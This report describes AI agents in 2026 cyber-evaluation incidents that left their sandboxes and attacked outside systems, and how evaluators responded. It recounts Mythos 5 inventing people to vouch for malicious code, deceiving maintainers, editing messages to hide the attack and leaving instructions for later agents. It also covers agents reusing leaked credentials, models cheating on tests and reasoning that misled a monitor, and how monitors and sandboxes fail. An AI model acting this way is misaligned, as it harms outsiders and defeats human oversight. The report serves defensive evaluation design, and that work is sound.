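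A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the technical report quoted by Willison, the agent seems to have mistakenly connected the project with its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to the project's maintainers. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also left instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

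GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. OpenAI says the model reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and set up an outside connection that did not work.

AISI gave several reasons for what happened:

- **Persistence.** The agents kept looking for new routes to the flag, and some of these involved deceiving people, although nobody had told them to do so.
- **Difficult and faulty tasks.** In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted area. In others, agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.
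- **Open access without dedicated monitoring.** AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it soon enough. Nobody had built a monitor to watch these evaluations as they ran.
- **Missing instructions.** AISI had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders or to avoid manipulating people. According to OpenAI, it had told them which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet.

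The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report also names the disabled filters as a possible factor. Closing the internet connection is the only change that would certainly have prevented these attacks on outsiders. Clearer instructions might have helped less than expected. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 during a replay of its own incident that only named systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of cases. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The worst AISI run lasted more than 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could have lost its effect well before the end.

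The testing itself caused this incident, though it was only a near miss. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, mainly because people were careful. A human reviewer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could reach only briefly. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's own systems. The institute admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

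Evaluations unrelated to hacking can also affect outsiders if they use live websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap general-purpose model, had to perform example tasks on random web pages. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which their system marked as spam. In another test, Mythos 5 used a state agency's data without paying the fee charged to visitors.

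### Six in 141,006 and ten in 122

Anthropic's original count comes to one run in 23,501 (0.0043%) and AISI's to about one in 12 (8.2%), a rate roughly 1,900 times higher. The comparison is a poor guide to which tests were more dangerous, because the two organisations counted different events.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. AISI's count would be at or near zero under Anthropic's standard. Anthropic's count would probably be higher under AISI's standard, because it would include runs in which a model tried to attack an outsider and failed.

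The two totals also cover different kinds of runs. AISI's agents were all attempting similar challenges with the internet deliberately open. Anthropic included any evaluation in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and has not said how many of those runs had a working connection. The choice of total can greatly change the rate. Dividing the same seven known Anthropic runs by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search gives one in 69 million. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations".

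The rate of misbehavior also varied by model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Zero in 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not independent, because some of AISI's agents influenced later ones.

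A low rate per run can still make an incident likely over a whole testing programme. If each run has a chance p of an incident, the chance that it passes without one is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that N of them all pass without one is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one incident is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of runs | P at 6 in 141,006 | P at 10 in 122 |
|---|---|---|
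| 1 | 0.004% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Irregular usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At Anthropic's break-in rate, the chance of at least one break-in would be 19% over 5,000 runs and 57% over four releases tested this way. To keep the chance below 1% over 100,000 runs, testers would need a rate of about one in 10 million per run, more than 400 times lower than Anthropic's.

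These figures are only illustrative, because a shared fault produces incidents in clusters. Four of Anthropic's six runs had the same cause. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs halves the rate and reduces the chance over 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%. A developer whose tests contain the fault may have several incidents, and other developers may never have one. Any undiscovered incidents would raise the rate.

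The same formula matters for interpreting the research model's decision to stop. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if it tended to repeat its previous decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Whether a false belief excuses the attack

Anthropic originally described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, and these exercises normally use realistic targets, so the models had some reason to treat what they found as simulated.

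A demolition worker whose manager says a building is empty has a good excuse for starting work. The excuse is weaker if the worker hears voices inside, and it fails if the worker would have gone ahead anyway. Anthropic's researchers could test both points for a model by replaying a transcript with different evidence and seeing what the model did. These experiments are more informative than the model's own account of its beliefs, because its written reasoning may not reveal what drives its actions.

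Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. In replays, it acted against the real company 69% of the time, and evidence that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. The model therefore seems to have acted partly because it believed it had permission, but it almost never checked. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that it was not authorised.

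The research model's belief about whether the internet was real also affected its behaviour. It always stopped when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. But the model had judged the evidence poorly. During the original run, it took only 31% of its observations as signs of the real internet, while separate copies shown each observation alone took 66% that way.

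Mythos 5's actions are the hardest to excuse as a mistake about whether its environment was real. Separate copies of the model judged 79% of its observations to be real, while the model itself judged about 1% to be real during the run. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not seen Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. It is harder to excuse the results of a second experiment, in which researchers added clearer evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of them. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live outside system stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

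Researchers also asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when they asked why it was going ahead. Even if 5% were accurate, it would be a poor reason to proceed, because an agent that attacked at those odds would hit a real target one time in 20.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier emphasis on operational failure and described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. The models had not pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. But Mythos 5's reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead an AI monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about half when it was removed.

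AISI's investigation of its own incident, published in October, reached a similar conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but weaker results. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that its target was a real person with no part in the test.

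That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the model. The two teams studied different attacks and put the information in different places, which may explain the conflict. Placement could matter because Mythos 5 responded much more to recent reminders than to older ones.

The researchers also found that Mythos 5 wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never made the opposite mistake. This could reflect a bias towards finishing the task. It could also come from training, because Anthropic's models have mostly practised in simulations, where assuming that a website is fake is usually correct.

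Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it regrets leaving out exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It left them out partly because staff found the version trained without them more usable. In later tests, adding a wider range of such exercises reduced biased reasoning.

Mythos 5 may also be unusual. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. In a new simulated test based on the incidents, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

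METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from before and after them, and AISI has said it plans a METR review of its own incident. Like the companies, outside investigators will have difficulty determining whether a model that causes harm in a simulation would behave better on real systems. In these tests, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Repeating the experiment on real systems would settle the question, but it would expose outsiders to the original danger. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model correctly identifies the simulation in its reasoning.

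## Isolation, monitoring and task design for AI evaluations

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its agents targeted outsiders in July. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tasks and test environments. AISI calls this the first phase of the work.

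Many of the cheapest precautions come before the agent starts.

### Matching the barrier to the model

A stronger sandbox costs more and takes longer to build, so evaluators try to match its strength to the model and the test. In August 2025 AISI released free software for this purpose. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three choices: which tools the model gets, how strongly the sandbox separates the model from the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over the network. The program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in. For high-risk evaluations, the toolkit offers virtual machines, each of which imitates a separate computer.

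A sandbox built on good software can still fail to contain a model. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's test framework and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Evaluators also need to know which sandboxes a model can escape. In March 2026 AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measure this. Such a test needs a second, stronger sandbox around the one under attack. Even if a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%. That would mean ten escapes in a thousand runs, and OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents in July.

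The word "sandbox" covers barriers of very different strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a scale for grading them from 0 to 4. At 0, nothing enforces the limit. At 1, the program inside can ignore it, as it could an instruction not to use the internet. At 2, other software enforces the limit, but an operator could change the settings. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly, and at 4, it is part of the system's structure.

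In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* introduced requirements for stronger isolation of code written by a model and of any software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet, as control of one shared package server had been in July.

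OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was training its leading models without live internet access. OpenAI combines sandboxes and virtual machines with a boundary that isolates the whole group of computers. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to get out or to contact agents they should not be able to reach.

These measures delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks while it strengthened its environments and monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many tests of Astra that had yet to move to more secure systems. Safety research was also delayed, although OpenAI gave it priority.

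### Network paths and invented names

One open route is enough to connect a sandbox to the internet, even if testers have closed all the others. The simplest check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox at the start of every run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. This check takes seconds and would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests.

It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents got out indirectly. Testers therefore have to list every machine the sandbox can contact, then everything those machines can contact, and so on until they reach a firm boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber-security agency, recommends a broader exercise in *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026). Before a test, an organisation should work out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection.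 The guidance covers tests with reduced safeguards and tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks.

AI models can help search for configuration errors. In July, AISI described how it had used leading models to look for them in its own research platform. But networks change, so a check can soon be out of date. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September, the month after OpenAI published its new requirements, one of its models used a network configuration error to reach the live internet during training.

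Evaluators should also record the exact configuration of each run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that customers ask what would happen if an evaluator discovered three months after a test that the environment had been faulty. With good records, the evaluator could identify the affected runs without searching every transcript. Irregular has since described work on documenting its setups and rechecking its environments.

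Testers can check an invented company's name against real domains in a few minutes, but Irregular's engineers missed a match, and somebody could register a matching domain after the check. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example" so that nobody can own them, but an agent may recognise these as artificial and behave differently. Testers can instead register a plausible domain for a few dollars a year, so that an agent that strays onto the internet finds a site they control.

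### Tasks with a solution

On 21 July 2026 AISI published a study in which all five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in its hacking evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each model cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor could have missed some cases.

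A setup error had made one of the tasks unsolvable. The model working on it used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. In Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI's researchers acknowledge that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI responded by further securing its own systems, which did not protect outsiders. Four days after the study appeared, other agents began the attacks on outsiders, again with open internet access and, in some runs, with a faulty task.

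AISI now plans extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The surest check is to run a known solution from start to finish in the environment the agent will use. A target can disappear partway through a test, as it did in one of Anthropic's incidents, so the test system should check throughout that the target is still there.

Impossible tasks also distort the result. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 60, it scores 60%, although it solved 75% of the solvable tasks. Removing the impossible tasks therefore makes a test safer and more accurate, whereas stronger isolation often makes it somewhat less realistic.

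Writing the solutions takes expert time, and it may not be feasible for tasks based on real software flaws that nobody has yet exploited. Evaluators will still want some of these tasks, because once a model solves every easier one, the easier tasks can't measure any further ability. Evaluators could mark these tasks as unconfirmed and run them separately, under stricter isolation.

### Instructions and a way to give up

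AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In a few sentences, a statement of scope can name the permitted targets, explain what the internet connection is for, forbid contact with real people, and tell the agent what to do if it finds something that may not be part of the exercise.

The statement also has to be true. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, and some of them used this to dismiss good evidence that they did have access. In such a case, a false assurance about the environment may be worse than saying nothing.

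Even accurate instructions don't work reliably, because a model may soon stop following them, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replays. ASD warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI likewise thinks good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.

An agent that cannot finish its task needs something else it is allowed to do. Testers can give it a command that ends the run without penalty and a way to message a human. They should test both before the run, since one of Anthropic's models repeatedly tried to quit with a command that did not work.

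The main drawback of letting a model exit a task is that it may give up too early. Suppose a model abandons 20 of 100 solvable tasks and would have solved 5 of them if it had continued. Its score is then 5 points too low, which could give false assurance about a dangerous ability. Testers can estimate this error by rerunning abandoned tasks that have known solutions, without the exit and in a more isolated environment. They can also include a few tasks known to be impossible and give credit for correctly reporting them. That would show whether the model uses the exit honestly, but it also recreates the conditions in which models have misbehaved, so these tasks need stricter isolation too.

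### Limits on access during the run

AISI already had detailed controls on network access in its other evaluations, but not in the simulated networks it uses for hacking tests. It is now building these controls there too, and staff must justify any decision to give agents internet access.

Testers usually list the addresses an agent may contact and block all others. Omitting a necessary site may make the task impossible, which is another reason to run the known solution under the same restrictions. The agent may still misuse a permitted site. AISI's worst incident took place largely on GitHub, an obvious place for an agent to look for tools. A stricter list would also limit what the agent can do at each address, for instance by letting it download files but not post messages or open accounts.

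Short-lived credentials limit the damage if an agent finds one it should not have. ASD recommends giving agents few permissions and issuing them passwords or access keys that expire quickly and that staff can revoke. A key that expires after an hour is of little use to an agent that finds it the next day. But runs that last more than a day would need a system that renews keys reliably, because an expired key could make the task unsolvable.

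Evaluators can also build a new machine for each run and destroy it afterwards. This deletes any notes the agent left on the machine, so later agents cannot build on them. Destroying the machines would have removed the message boards at OpenAI only if it had included the shared servers that held them. It would not have removed the instructions that AISI's agent left on GitHub. Destroying a machine also destroys evidence, so the test system has to copy its records, as they are made, to a place the agent cannot alter.

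### Monitoring an agent that is allowed to attack

AISI's general security monitoring detected the July incident on its fourth day. NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to the summer's incidents by calling for real-time oversight, because detecting problems afterwards would not be enough.

Monitoring is unusually difficult in a hacking evaluation. Ordinary security software detects signs of an attack, such as a program probing other machines or trying stolen passwords. The agent produces those signs constantly because it has been told to attack a practice system. An attack on a server outside the test may look the same except for the address. Staff who leave the usual alarms on will get thousands of alerts about permitted activity, but turning them off means they may miss an attack on an outside system.

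Suppose agents take 100,000 actions and aim 50 of them at outsiders. A monitor that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted actions raises 45 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 23 is real. Staff who have looked into twenty false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next alert.

Monitoring is much easier when evaluators have a complete list of the addresses an agent may contact, because a monitor can flag any connection to an address not on the list, whatever the agent is doing there. If the agent has open internet access, the monitor has to judge whether a site is relevant to the task, and sometimes why the agent is contacting it. Evaluators who give agents more access therefore also need better monitoring.

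OpenAI's system works in stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something suspicious, other models review the agent's reasoning and actions, and investigating agents can then read the full record. In the example above, a second monitor with the same accuracy would cut the false alerts from about 1,000 to 10 while keeping 41 of the 45 correct ones.

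That calculation assumes the monitors make independent mistakes, but a shared cause can make both fail, as with backup engines. If an agent's written reasoning misleads one monitor, as Mythos 5's did, a second monitor reading the same text could easily make the same mistake. Having one monitor look only at the agent's actions would help.

Monitoring also makes models more expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing the monitored models need. The company requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

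There is some evidence that the system works. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI had not designed the system with that event in mind. The monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

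Even this may be too slow for some kinds of harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that hour, an agent could publish harmful software and outsiders could install it, as happened in Anthropic's tests. AISI wants its new monitoring to be able to block actions as well as report them. Blocking is faster, but a false alarm then interrupts a legitimate test.

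Monitors may also become less reliable as models change. In AISI's cheating study, some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step that broke the rules, and others considered whether an action was cheating and took it anyway. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring methods are still poorly understood.

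### The dispute over internet access

Cutting the internet connection would avoid much of this trouble, but it may also change what a test measures. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), described this problem before the incidents. Real attackers normally have internet access, so a test without it may not represent a realistic threat. If a model scores badly only because it could not download a common tool, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

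Gekker and colleagues also gave a reason to disconnect models during tests. If a test asks a model to find a software flaw that is already described online, a connected model can look it up, and the test then measures how well the model uses known flaws, not whether it can discover new ones. AISI's models and OpenAI's agents both searched for answers online. For some questions, a disconnected test is therefore more valid as well as safer.

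On 13 October 2026, several hundred scientists published an open letter asking organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt highly reliable containment immediately and "initially default to air gapping", which means isolating the models from outside networks. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives the number of signatories as 463, from 34 countries, and Infocom reports a list of 499.

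The signatories want models' access restricted initially, but they also want an international body to develop standards for safely expanding it, including to the internet, and to track containment failures. Until those standards exist, they want any permissions for connected models to reflect how poorly people can predict a model's behaviour.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence that AI threatens human existence. The signatories also called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's view is a weak objection to the letter's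 advice on testing, because disconnection protects outsiders whether the test is badly engineered or the model behaves badly.

A stronger objection is that the letter is too broad. It covers deployment as well as testing, and the leading general-purpose models can all carry out cyberattacks to some degree. Read strictly, the default would take many existing products offline until the new standards were ready. The demand is much easier to meet for evaluations, and practice has already moved towards it. OpenAI trains its leading models offline, and AISI treats internet access as an exception. The remaining dispute is mostly over who should approve the exceptions and whether the evaluator's own judgement is enough. AISI's experience supports the letter here, because the institute had judged open access acceptable and then failed to revisit that judgement as models improved.

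### Between an open and a closed test

Testers rarely need the whole internet. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it could have supplied those tools from a local copy. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to test agents in stages. Agents would start in simulated networks with copied services and invented targets, then move to closely watched environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with human approval for some actions.

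| Design | What the agent can use | What the result may miss | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete disconnection | Whatever testers put in the sandbox | Ability that depends on outside tools or facts | A connection that nobody noticed |
| Local copies of software and web pages | A fixed library | Uses of anything testers did not copy | The machine holding the copies has its own connection |
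| Simulated services | Imitation websites, email and people | How real people and systems would respond | An agent that gets out treats real systems as simulated |
| List of approved sites | Selected parts of the internet | Attacks that need other sites | Harm to an approved site or its users |
| Live access with human approval | Most of the internet, slowly | What the agent could do at full speed | Tired reviewers approve too much |

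Local copies seem the best replacement for downloads, provided the machine holding them has no route to the internet. Staff can load new files onto it between runs.

Simulated services are harder to build well. A model playing a software maintainer may be easier or harder to deceive than a person, so a successful deception in the simulation is weak evidence of how often it would work outside. Agents may also recognise that a service is simulated. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute and one of its operators, and reconstructed part of its research history, despite measures to prevent this.

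A simulation can still be useful for studying what a model tries to do. In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Those attempts put nobody outside the institute at risk.

The staff time needed for human approval adds up quickly. If each of AISI's 122 runs had produced 50 requests to contact outside sites, and each request had taken a minute to review, staff would have spent about 100 hours on them. Reviewers could save time by allowing read access to whole sites and examining only requests to post or log in.

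Evaluators could measure how much realism they lose offline by repeating a small sample of tasks with supervised internet access. If the model solved 40% of these tasks offline and 50% online, they could allow for a gap of about ten percentage points when interpreting later offline results. The gap might be different for a new model that uses the internet more skilfully, so they would have to repeat the comparison from time to time. This would still involve the risk of a live connection, but for a few dozen runs instead of thousands.

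## Stopping, reporting and answering for a test that goes wrong

Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alert to agents in the ExploitGym run and then let the run continue. The company has since been drawing up clearer rules on which teams must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### The burden of proof

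A stop condition is an event that operators agree, before a test, will oblige them to halt it. A crew testing a boiler might agree to stop if the pressure drops by a tenth of a bar. Agreeing beforehand helps because people in the middle of a test usually want to finish it. When the foundry workers in New Jersey heard a hiss, they first thought of shutting down, but then raised the pressure.

OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue a run. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the run, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

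Suppose pausing a run after an alert costs $20,000 in idle computers and delay, while letting a real break-in continue costs $2 million. Continuing then costs, on average, $2 million times the chance that the alert is real, so pausing is cheaper whenever that chance is above 1%. In the earlier monitoring example, about one alert in 23 (4.3%) was real, so staff should pause even though the alert is probably false.

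The answer can change if most of the harm falls on outsiders. A company that bears only a tenth of the $2 million, and ignores the rest, would pause only if p were above 10%, so it would let the same run continue. A fixed rule can correct for this, and so can making the company pay for the damage it does to others.

OpenAI's rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run in June if someone had given the alert the highest severity rating. The alert was genuine, but staff wrongly thought it did not matter. If they had rated it too low, the rule would have had no effect, just as the Apollo 1 rehearsal had no rescue team because of NASA's hazard ratings.

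Half an hour may still be too long, because The Decoder's figures for the Hugging Face attack work out to about 150 actions in that time. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

### The American agencies' ten practices

On 16 October 2026, three American government agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when organisations train or test advanced AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps protect the country's computer systems from attack. The document is called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident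 Response Practices* explains. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said the practices were particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these limits can be implicit, and that an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near miss is an event that was not an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

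The agencies' definition depends on whether the agent departed from its task, not on whether the test caused harm.

| Event | Test-induced incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An AISI agent tries to plant malicious code, and a reviewer rejects it | Yes, as a near miss | Probably yes, because the agent went beyond its task |
| During a test, an attacker's text on a web page tricks an agent into harming someone | Yes | No, because the attacker directed it |
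| Test data causes the 1979 NORAD alarm | Yes, as a near miss | No, because no AI agent was involved |

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the exclusion of agents that an attacker has tricked. The victim suffers the same damage whether the agent was tricked or exceeded its task on its own. But the distinction is useful for prevention, because the two failures need different corrections.

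### Shutting down and keeping the evidence

When an agent does something it should not, the agencies want operators to shut down the affected run automatically and pause similar agents. They also want a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without one, operators could mistake a broken monitor's lack of alerts for a sign that the agent is behaving well.

Stopping one computer may not be enough to stop an agent. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an agent may have access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Operators therefore also have to cancel any passwords and keys the agent obtained and remove anything it left behind that would let it back in.

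The cleanup can destroy evidence, so the agencies advise operators to keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), earlier versions saved during training, the test environment and the logs. The logs should include actions that the controls blocked, since these show what the agent was trying to do. These records matter especially for AI because a model can behave differently when run again under similar conditions.

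Investigators should check key facts themselves and use models from a different family to check the analysis. METR's team instead relied on one of the models involved in the attack. A model from another developer could also make mistakes, but it would have less in common with the agents under investigation.

Keeping the evidence does not guarantee that outsiders can use it, as METR found when it could not run OpenAI's research model. Companies may also have to reconcile keeping these records with privacy rules and their own schedules for deleting data, according to National Law Review.

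### Permission to restart

Before agents resume work, operators should rebuild the environment from known clean copies, fix the flaws the agents used, and confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. They should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it. Senior leaders should approve the restart only if they accept the remaining risk, which the organisation should record.

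It makes sense to require more authority to restart a test than to stop one. An unnecessary stop usually wastes some time and money, while a mistaken restart exposes people to the danger again. British Columbia's rules for pressure tests similarly let anyone on site stop the work, but require the regulator to accept the procedure for the most energetic gas tests before work begins.

These checks might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI rebuilt its package server before resuming its evaluations on 7 July, but its agents soon found new ways to reach the internet. A replay would have tested the old route. The agencies also recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, and such attacks would have had a better chance of finding the new routes. Approval from senior leaders would have helped only if they had known about the message board,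 and the people responsible for the response did not know about it.

If a developer punishes a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning not to cheat. The agencies therefore advise developers to recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

### Who investigates

OpenAI led the investigation of its own incident, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's first statement, its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. METR's separate investigation was much narrower in scope. It did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies, according to beSpacific (2026), which reproduces part of METR's text. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging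 Face incident*.

Soon after the break-in became public, METR had made a more ambitious proposal that AI companies log every serious case of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

METR's investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. The investigators would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, including any training that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned changes would remove it. METR's remit at OpenAI did not include assessing the planned changes.

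Researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and permission to run the models. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

In May, before the summer's incidents, METR published a report documenting 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The agents escaped sandboxes, gained permissions they should not have had, invented results or hid what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information for the study.

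The 44 cases show that the Hugging Face incident was not an isolated lapse, but they do not give a rate of test accidents, because the study covered agents that the companies use internally and so included ordinary work as well as tests. The number of cases explains why METR wants to select the worst ones, since one team that needed two months for each would take more than seven years to finish all 44.

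Aviation has a more developed system for investigating accidents. Under international rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records, and its reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers help because they know the aircraft, but the board writes the report. By contrast, METR had to negotiate its questions with OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information from the result.

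Researchers can replay an AI agent's transcript many times, changing one condition each time, as Anthropic did. This could give AI investigators a great advantage over aviation investigators, who can't repeat a crash that way, but only if the company lets them use the model.

### Faults discovered months later

Searching old transcripts for misconduct can miss cases, as Anthropic's first search did. Records of how each test was set up show more reliably which runs a fault affected, but customers may have no right to them.

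The commentary in SC Media proposes that customers who pay for AI evaluations write such a right into their contracts. For every run, the evaluator would record the date, the version of the test environment, the network rules, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the system. The contract would then give the customer two further rights:

- **Notification.** The evaluator would have to tell the customer about any serious fault in a system its tests had used, even if the fault came to light during another customer's test.
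- **Tracing.** The customer could ask the evaluator to find out which of its past runs had used the faulty setup.

Irregular notified the parties affected by its open connection, but a smaller customer might have less influence over its evaluator and would benefit more from a contractual right to be notified. The commentary limits the duty to notify to serious faults in systems that the customer's own runs passed through, so an evaluator would not have to report every bug to every customer.

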